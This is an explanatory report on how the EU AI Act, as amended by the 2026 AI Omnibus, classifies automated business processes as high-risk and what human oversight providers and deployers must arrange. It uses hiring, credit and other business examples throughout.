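# How far the EU AI Act limits business processes that run without human involvement

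## The AI Act's roles, duties and timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to August 2028. It covers firms that supply or use AI systems in the EU, as well as firms abroad if people use their systems' output in the EU. A firm that wants software to sort job applications or answer loan requests with no employee involved must comply with both the AI Act and an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 governs decisions about people made solely by automated means. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and postponed many of its duties.

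Under the AI Act, the duties attached to an AI system depend on the risk of its use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk uses, the second level, are lawful, but most of the Act's requirements apply to them. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The third level covers systems such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Hardly any duties apply to the remaining systems. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited risk or none. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

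A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III or if it is a safety-relevant part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt from high-risk classification. The Act has no separate risk level for full automation. Article 3 describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and counts decisions among their possible outputs. Software that matches invoices without supervision will normally be in the lowest risk level, while a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter checks every ranking.

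### Provider and deployer

When a retail chain buys a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, the software company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The chain is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority in its work. Article 3 defines both roles, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the amended article. Annex III lists recruitment tools, including those that filter applications, so this tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

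The software house must do most of the work before sale. It has to manage the tool's risks, run a quality management system and design the tool so that people can oversee it. It then takes the tool through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the tool meets the Act's requirements. After that it signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

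Article 26 governs how the chain uses the tool. The chain must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must monitor the tool, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. The chain is free to decide how to organise its own staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

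This division of labour means that how far the chain can automate hiring depends partly on the instructions that come with the tool. Under Article 14, the provider identifies the oversight measures before sale and either builds them into the system or leaves them for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, a chain that lets the tool reject applicants unattended will breach Article 26 once that article applies, even if the Act does not require such confirmation for hiring tools in general.

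A deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for firms that assemble their own automation. If the chain uses a general-purpose assistant not sold for recruitment to rank applicants, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that builds a tool under its own name purely for in-house use is both provider and deployer, because the Act treats supply for one's own use as putting a system into service.

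### Three arrangements of human involvement

Discussions of the Act often blur the differences in how much a person does in an automated process. With a human in the loop, a person approves or makes each decision before it takes effect. In the retail chain, a recruiter would read the tool's ranking and decide whom to reject before any applicant heard anything.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The tool would send the rejections, and a recruiter would watch the results as they came in and could halt the tool or reverse a rejection.

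With no human at all, the tool would send the rejections with nobody watching. A manager who chose the settings at the start, or who reads a quarterly report, does not count as a human on the loop, because that manager cannot intervene while the system is working.

One process can combine these arrangements. The chain might let the tool act alone in inviting strong candidates to interview but leave rejections to a recruiter, so it makes sense to classify each kind of decision separately. Article 3 defines some seventy terms, but none of the three arrangements. The Act instead uses the concept of human oversight, which means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system while it is in use. The GDPR's test is whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision, so a process with a human on the loop could satisfy one law and still breach the other.

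### What applies when

The dates below follow the amended Article 113 and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies from then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibitions | Binding |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of makers of general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and penalties | Binding |
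| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; start of enforcement for the rules already in application | Binding |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators marketed before August 2026 | Binding |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Not yet binding |
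| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products | Not yet binding |

In December 2026, the AI Act does not require the retail chain to have anyone oversee its hiring tool. The chain must still support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks, though the AI Omnibus has softened the wording of this duty. The Act's prohibitions also apply, so the tool may not infer candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews. The transparency duties cover any chatbot that talks to applicants. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the rejections themselves and is, for now, the more immediate constraint on a process without human involvement.

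Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer after a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Article 113 sets no special date for this right, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a rejected applicant would probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

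The AI Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### How the dates moved

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 after companies and member states complained that the technical standards they needed did not exist. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official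 Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU attributed the postponement to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities, and to the risk that keeping the old date would significantly raise compliance costs. The standards matter because a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, gives firms that follow it a presumption of compliance once it is cited in the Official Journal. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research note last updated in October 2026, records that the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the bodies were still developing the rest. Whether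 these delays justified the postponement is disputed.

The Data Omnibus, a companion proposal also from November 2025, would amend the GDPR and other data laws. It is still under negotiation, so Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed.

### Systems already on the market

For high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant new date, Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the system later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption covers a retail chain that uses the system as well as the software company that supplies it. The Act's prohibitions apply to these systems regardless.

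The exemption is wider than it first appears because, according to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market. If the software house sells its first copy in March 2027 and the chain buys one in 2029, the chain's copy is still exempt, provided the design has not changed significantly since the first sale. A private firm could in principle run such a tool for years without any duty under the AI Act to assign someone to oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable exemption for older systems.

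How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change, which is unclear for software that its maker updates every few weeks. The concept of a type and model suits lifts better than a cloud service whose supplier may replace the underlying language model overnight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives "substantially modified" as the trigger, but that is a different term from "significant change". Article 3 defines a substantial modification partly by reference to the provider's initial conformity assessment, which an older system never had to undergo. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and firms may have to apply them to significant changes by analogy.

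Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, whether or not they have been changed. This provision is in the article on systems already on the market, so the more natural reading is that a new system first sold to a public authority in 2028 for an Annex III use would have to comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents the 2030 date as an extended deadline for all high-risk systems supplied to the public sector.

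### Fines and enforcers

Article 99 caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties of providers and deployers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a retail group with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and for the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, the lower of the two figures applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to an authority.

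These are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority must weigh, among other things, the gravity of the breach, whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently, how far it cooperated, and what technical and organisational measures it had in place. Because of the last factor, earlier compliance work may count in a firm's favour even if it fell short. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority can fine a firm for breaching them.

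Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which do most of the enforcement. They can order a firm to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, and anyone who suspects an infringement may complain to them. Under Article 82, they must also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so even a compliant system may have to be changed or taken out of use.

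The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over some systems, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model. As exceptions, national authorities remain responsible for certain sectors, such as financial institutions and law enforcement. The retail chain would answer to its national authority in either case, because the AI Office's competence covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR separately.

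### Two separate questions

The retail chain faces a legal question and a commercial one. The legal question is whether its tool may reject applicants with no recruiter involved, and whether the answer changes in December 2027. The answers, where they exist, are in the statutes, official guidance and court rulings. The commercial question is whether to set up oversight, risk management and training now, a year before the high-risk duties bind the chain. That depends on what the work costs, how often human checks catch errors, and whether early preparation reduces the chain's risk or makes its legal position more certain. A clear legal answer would not settle the commercial question, because a duty can be certain to apply in December 2027 while most of the standards that would show a firm how to meet it are still in draft, and some firms may reasonably prefer to wait for them.

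## Which automated processes count as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight and risk management only for high-risk systems, so a firm that wants to run a process unattended needs to know how the Act would classify it. The test in Article 6 depends mainly on what a system is for, and much less on how far the system acts alone. None of the high-risk rules apply before December 2027, so any classification in December 2026 is provisional.

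The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains the most detailed reading of the test. It was published on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for a final version. Businesses could propose changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Adoption is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines do not bind firms, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on the guidelines.

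### The test step by step

A firm must first establish whether its software is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission points out that some automated decision-making systems do not meet this definition. For example, a script that rejects every application without a postcode follows a rule that a programmer wrote, so it will generally fall outside the Act, even if it rejects many people.

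The system then has to meet the conditions for either Annex I or Annex III. A system that is an Annex I product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. For Annex III, the system's intended purpose must include a listed use. The list is exhaustive, so a use that merely resembles a listed one does not count.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything will count as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable and the provider has not consistently excluded them. An exclusion in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's own examples promote the excluded use.

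The European Commission concludes that human involvement cannot take a system off the Annex III list, because it does not change the system's purpose. When the Commission considers adding new uses to the list, however, Article 7 requires it to weigh how autonomously the systems act and whether a person can override them.

The last step is to check whether one of four exemptions applies. Here the role of people becomes relevant.

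### Safety components after the AI Omnibus

The term "safety component" matters for both Annex I products and critical infrastructure in Annex III. It covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The AI Omnibus narrowed the first part of this definition, so a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke).

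A new paragraph in Article 6 also excludes systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, such as software that shortens waiting times for a lift. However, under the next paragraph, the exclusion does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a fault in the waiting-time software could open the doors between floors, the software is a safety component whatever its purpose. Firms therefore still have to work out what happens when a system fails, so the change helps them less than the list of exclusions suggests. A third new paragraph disregards third-party assessments that a product needs only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

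For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission would apply this only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. On this reading, a system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, but one that forecasts energy demand or serves only cybersecurity is not.

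The Commission's draft guidelines predate the adoption of the AI Omnibus, and one of their examples does not fit easily with the new text. The Commission does not classify a tool that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability. The test in Article 6 is now whether a failure would endanger health and safety, and the article does not mention a direct link.

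### The business uses in Annex III

Recruitment is the high-risk use that most employers will encounter. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission considers it enough that a tool appreciably influences the process, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not decide who gets the job. The rule protects freelancers as well as employees. Tools that candidates use for themselves, such as one that tailors a CV to a vacancy, are not covered.

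The employment rules also cover systems that decide promotion, termination or the terms of a working relationship, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The Commission includes decisions that a manager formally takes while relying significantly on the system's output. In one of its examples, a tutoring platform deactivates the accounts of self-employed teachers with low ratings, which the Commission treats as termination. Everyday arrangements, such as desk allocation or lunch break times, are not significant enough to count.

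Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or establish their credit scores. It does not cover systems that assess only companies. Systems that only set prices are also excluded, even if they use a credit score from elsewhere, but a system that combines scoring and pricing is high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines would limit the rule to essential services, including ordinary loans, mortgages, housing and telecommunications, and would exclude travel loans and premium credit cards. The credit rule itself does not contain this limit, which comes from the heading of the section on essential services, so a travel lender cannot be sure of the exclusion until the guidelines are final or a court has ruled.

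The credit rule exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Under the draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the lender may then use the output in a credit assessment.

An AI system used in insurance is high-risk only if it assesses risks or sets prices for natural persons in life and health insurance, so systems for car and home insurance fall outside the rule. The European Commission also excludes claims management, even in health insurance. An insurer will therefore have to meet the high-risk duties if it uses AI to price a health policy, but could use AI to refuse claims under the same policy without meeting them. The refusal may well be the more serious decision for the policyholder, and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions can still apply to it. The insurance rule has no exception for fraud detection, so a fraud feature avoids the high-risk duties only if it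 is a separate system.

In education, the listed uses are determining admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. They cover private institutions and adult education. For firms that train their own staff, the employment rules matter more. A tool that scores employees in training is high-risk if the scores are used in appraisals or promotion decisions, but not if it only gives feedback to people who chose to take part.

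The number of business systems these uses cover is uncertain. The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but it gives no percentage. An average would be of little use for assessing a particular firm anyway, because a recruitment agency might depend on a high-risk system for most of its work while a wholesaler might have none.

### The four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it meets any of four conditions in Article 6(3), on the grounds that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and Osborne Clarke warned that they may cover fewer systems than many providers expect. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

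| Exemption | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking applicants' bar membership against an official register | Staff look into any membership that the tool cannot confirm |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of finished promotion reports | Managers have already made the recommendation and given the ratings |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing completed hiring decisions with anonymised data | Recruiters made the decisions, and the tool does not touch current ones |
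| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | The official assesses the individual case |

A procedural tool loses its exemption when it evaluates the material it handles. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but scoring them or labelling documents as more or less useful is not. To stay exempt, a preparatory tool may supply general information but not a recommendation on the specific case.

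A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Simple classification by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. The rule applies only to systems already on the Annex III list, so profiling customers for marketing does not by itself make a shop's system high-risk.

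An AI system can count as high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person a decision is about. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool could otherwise have been exempt, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system in the EU database. The AI Omnibus kept both duties, though neither applies until December 2027. The assessment must identify the Annex III use and the exemption, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider and deployer are then exempt from the high-risk duties for that system. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified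 a system to avoid the rules.

### When removing a person ends an exemption

Several exemptions appear to depend on a person making the assessment. If so, a firm could make an exempt tool high-risk by removing that person from the process, without changing the software.

The wording of two exemptions in Article 6(3) supports this argument. One covers tools that improve the result of a "previously completed human activity", so a person must have completed the activity first. The other covers tools that detect deviations from past decisions. These must not replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review", which the European Commission interprets as a meaningful and comprehensive review. An employer might use such a tool to compare finished promotion decisions with earlier ones, but the exemption would no longer apply if the tool automatically reversed the unusual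 ones.

It is less clear whether a preparatory task must lead to a human decision. An assessment must follow the task, but the test in the Act's preamble is whether a system affects the substance of decision-making, "whether human or automated". Software that extracts text from applications could therefore remain preparatory even if another system takes the decision. That would not help the firm much, because an AI system that evaluates the applicants would itself be high-risk, and the Commission treats linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out a chain of linked actions.

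Whether a tool for a procedural task stays exempt once a firm removes the person involved depends on what that person was doing. An interview-scheduling tool does not assess candidates, so it stays exempt if the firm removes the employee who used to confirm the appointments. But if the firm automatically rejected every applicant whose bar membership a tool could not confirm, an error in the register could lead it to reject a qualified lawyer. It would then be hard to argue that the tool did not materially influence the outcome.

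The argument therefore holds only where the person exercised judgement rather than doing clerical work. A provider also cannot gain an exemption by adding a human approval step to a tool that scores or recommends candidates.

Responsibility for the change is less clear. A tool's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If a provider sells an exempt tool on the condition that staff review its output, a customer that drops the review has arguably changed the tool's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

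### Six cases

A system that matches suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and releases the payments is not high-risk, because it serves none of the purposes listed in Annex III. The high-risk rules therefore do not require anyone to oversee it. It would become high-risk if the firm also used it to rate purchasing clerks by their error rates, because evaluating workers' performance is a listed use.

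A refund chatbot is not high-risk, even if it refuses refunds by itself, because it does not assess creditworthiness or control access to an essential service. The firm must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, a duty that already applies. A telephone version that infers anger from a caller's voice is an emotion recognition system, which is normally high-risk when a firm uses it on customers. Analysing the tone of typed messages does not make a chatbot an emotion recognition system, because the content of the messages is not biometric data.

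A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk. The European Commission describes one that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a top-five list. Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The Commission's *Employment* page for firms also gives job matching and ranking tools as an example. No exemption can apply, because these tools evaluate individuals using their personal data, which is profiling.

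Card-fraud blocking is not high-risk, even if the system declines payments without any employee seeing them. The system looks for suspicious transactions and does not assess whether the customer can repay a debt, and the exception for fraud detection would cover it in any case. A bank could not use that exception for a credit-scoring model that also spots forged payslips, because fraud detection would not be the model's main purpose. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the risk class, and may matter to a customer whose card stays blocked.

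Whether automatic shift allocation is high-risk depends on the data it uses. A scheduler that uses only workers' stated availability, qualifications and distance from the site will generally fall outside Annex III. One that also uses punctuality, customer ratings or how often a worker declines shifts is high-risk, because it allocates work according to behaviour. The law firm Faegre Drinker counts shift-scheduling algorithms among the tools that the Commission treats as presumptively high-risk, but the draft is more lenient on allocation by availability. Even a firm whose scheduler uses no behavioural data should check its effects, because the Commission regards a significant change to someone's regular working hours as a decision on the terms of the working relationship, which is a separate ground for high-risk classification.

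General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. If a firm licenses an AI agent to handle email and spreadsheets, and a manager later tells it to screen job applicants, the agent is then doing high-risk work, because screening is a listed use and involves profiling. The work is still high-risk if it is split into small steps, such as opening files, extracting qualifications and drafting rejections, because the steps count together.

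The vendor's description of the product determines who has to meet the provider's duties. If the vendor clearly excluded hiring in its instructions, contract and marketing, the agent was not high-risk when the firm bought it. By using it for hiring, the firm has changed its purpose, and Article 25 makes the firm the provider. From December 2027 the firm would need a risk management system and a conformity assessment for software it did not build and may not be able to inspect. If the vendor advertised the agent for any office task and excluded nothing, the Commission considers the agent to have been high-risk from the start. The vendor is then the provider and the firm only a deployer. A buyer should therefore keep the sales materials as well as the contract.

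It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to count as having modified a system's purpose. Article 25 clearly covers a firm that configures an agent for recruitment and gives it to the whole personnel department, but it is arguable whether it also covers a manager who types a single instruction. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

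## Whether human oversight means a person in every decision

A firm with a high-risk system has to arrange human oversight, but it is not obvious that a person must approve every output. Whether one must depends mainly on Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets duties for providers, and on the first three paragraphs of Article 26, which set duties for deployers. The AI Omnibus postponed both articles until December 2027 at the earliest but did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows.

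In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Until those appear, firms have to work from the text of the Act, academic and legal commentary, a Spanish guideline and a draft standard.

### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including a suitable interface, so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. A thorough review before launch is therefore not enough. Because the overseers must be human, a second AI system may help them but cannot replace them.

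Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot avoid the oversight requirement by showing that its model is accurate, though a more accurate model may justify lighter measures.

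That follows from paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build some measures into the system and leave others to the deployer. For example, a firm that sells credit-scoring software might build in a function that holds back uncertain cases, and state in the instructions that a trained credit officer must look at them.

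Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The examples below are illustrations for a lender.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A credit officer knows that the model is weak on recent immigrants, and can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Training includes files that the model scored wrongly |
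| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which factors lowered the score |
| Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can take a file out of the automated process, or turn a refusal into an approval |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A button halts all decisions and keeps pending applications in a queue |

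The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the arrangements can be simpler where less is at stake.

Effective oversight depends on the overseer and the workplace as well as the software. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, organises the requirements of Article 14 around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A stop button is of little use to a clerk who needs a manager's permission to press it, or who has no time to look at what the system is doing.

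Only paragraph 5 of the article makes action depend on human confirmation. It covers remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If a stadium operator uses such a system to find banned fans, assuming other laws allow it, at least two people must confirm each match before a steward approaches anyone. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

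### What the deployer must staff

The deployer's duties take up much less space. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions under paragraph 1 and assign qualified overseers with the necessary support under paragraph 2, while paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own staff.

Article 26 does not specify a number of overseers, a job title or a ratio of people to decisions. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. At many companies, McClune writes, it is a former senior employee who was let go and then brought back as a contractor to supervise the software.

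The Act also has no provision that plainly tells deployers to keep a high-risk system under human oversight, as Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, notes in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle. Read literally, Article 26(2) might govern only whom a deployer assigns to oversight if it chooses to have any. Wojdyło rejects that reading because it would let any deployer omit a safeguard that the Act's preamble describes as necessary. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they carry out oversight in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, which makes sense only if oversight is mandatory for them. These arguments are convincing, and a firm would take a considerable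 risk by relying on the literal reading.

The provider's instructions can therefore require a person in every decision even where Article 14 would not. If the instructions require only a monthly sample, a lender may check more files but not fewer. If they do not mention oversight, the provider has probably breached its duties, but the lender must still assign someone under Article 26(2) and decide how much that person should review. A cautious provider has an incentive to require a lot of human checking, since the deployer pays for it. Buyers should read the instructions before estimating how many jobs a system will eliminate.

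### The argument that nobody has to approve each decision

The word "can" in paragraph 1 is the plainest support for this view. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper that models penalties for failed oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that one be present. In the article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly described oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm.

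However, the word "can" appears in a duty of the provider. It shows that a provider may sell a system that runs without waiting for approval, but the deployer may not leave that system unwatched, because Article 26(2) still requires someone to oversee it. If *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) means that nobody needs to be on duty, it goes further than the two articles together allow.

The word "commensurate" also gives the permissive view limited support. Paragraph 3 lists the level of autonomy among the factors, so the Act evidently allows for some high-risk systems to act by themselves. But greater autonomy, like greater risk, is a reason for stronger oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), takes the same approach in a checklist on automated decisions, calling for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepting lighter methods where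 it is low. Such a sliding scale is hard to reconcile with requiring a person in every decision, but the oversight needed at its upper end may well include one.

The two-person rule in paragraph 5 also suggests that Article 14 does not require a person to check every output. If it did, paragraph 5 would hardly need to forbid action on unverified matches. No other paragraph contains a general requirement for one checker to which paragraph 5 could be adding a second. Elsewhere, the Act is explicit when it requires a person's involvement. Article 26(10) bars police from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on certain biometric identifications made after the event. Wojdyło adds the rule on predicting crime by profiling, which allows such systems only in support of a human assessment.

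Two smaller details of the text also suggest that the Act allows high-risk systems to make decisions by themselves. Article 14(4) mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform decisions by people, which implies that other high-risk systems do not leave the decision to people. Article 26(11) refers to Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions". The words "make decisions" would be unnecessary if the Act prohibited high-risk systems from deciding by themselves.

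A lender could employ a person for every decision and still fail Article 14. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar result from the concept of oversight. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, and a person on the loop to a switch that can redirect or stop a process already running by itself. They define an overseer as the second kind, someone prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene. Having to click "approve" on every file therefore does not make a clerk an overseer. Baum and Laux state that they are not interpreting the Act's own terms, so their paper is more useful for explaining why an approval step differs from oversight than as legal authority.

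### The stricter reading

The stricter reading starts from Article 14(4)(d), under which overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. On this reading, overseers cannot use this power in practice if nobody ever looks at the refusals a system sends out, or if its decisions take effect faster than the person watching can react.

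Wojdyło gives the most detailed version of this reading and applies it only to irreversible outputs. In his example, an AI system monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so an overseer must review each case before the removal takes effect, with enough time to judge it. Watching the system in general, or reviewing a sample of removals afterwards, would come too late.

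For reversible outputs, he would let overseers review decisions afterwards, and only those that the affected people challenge, although he recommends testing a selection of the others too. He also accepts that the power to stop the system in Article 14(4)(e) might require only general supervision, since its purpose may be to correct faults for the future. He finds no general duty to have a person in the loop, but he would require a check of each case where the harm is permanent.

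Baum and Laux distinguish oversight that can still change the current decision from periodic review that changes only how the system behaves later. The wording of Article 14(4)(d) supports this distinction. A person can "reverse" only an output that already exists, so the Act does not forbid every decision that takes effect before a person has seen it. But reviewing last month's statistics does not reverse anything. A firm that relies on periodic review alone gives its overseers no power over a particular situation, and would have trouble complying with Article 14(4)(d) even on a generous reading.

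Deciding what counts as reversible is the hard part. A lender can reopen a refused mortgage application, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. A recruiter can withdraw a rejection only until someone else has the job. Many business decisions are reversible for a few days and then gradually become irreversible, so a sensible test would be whether a person can correct the error before it does lasting harm. The Act does not state this test, and no court has ruled on a breach of Article 14 because the article does not yet apply.

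Proportionality might soften the stricter reading in some cases. Wojdyło accepts that providers can adjust how intensive a measure is, but warns against using the word "appropriate" as an excuse to leave one out. He expects that some systems will have to run more slowly to allow real oversight. People who draw on data protection law may also favour more human involvement. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested to Andrews that firms could learn from the GDPR's standard of a "meaningful" human role.

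### What the Spanish guideline recommends

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), is more demanding than most commentators. Its guideline on human oversight, last revised on 10 December 2025, usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume. It does "not particularly" recommend a person on the loop, because the system might affect fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse.

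AESIA uses the second term more narrowly than most, to mean a fully automated action that a person can review and reverse only afterwards. Someone who watches the system live, or who can stop a decision before it takes effect, does not fit neatly into either of its categories. Its objection therefore applies most strongly to review after the event.

The guideline gives two invented examples. In the first, a system proposes how much public aid a family should receive, and an official validates each amount. AESIA considers a person in the loop necessary because of the effect on the family, and practicable because the decision need not be instant. In the second, a system proposes doses for an insulin pump, and a doctor confirms or adjusts each one before the patient receives it, because an error could endanger the patient's health. Both decisions are more serious than most in a business process,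 and neither example shows how AESIA would treat a decision on a small consumer loan, for instance.

Whatever the arrangement, AESIA wants a way to switch the system off immediately and a log of both what the system proposed and what the responsible person did. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds in to produce deliberate mistakes in a test environment so that the deployer can check whether staff notice them. For example, a lender could give its officers a test file with an absurdly high credit limit and record who approves it.

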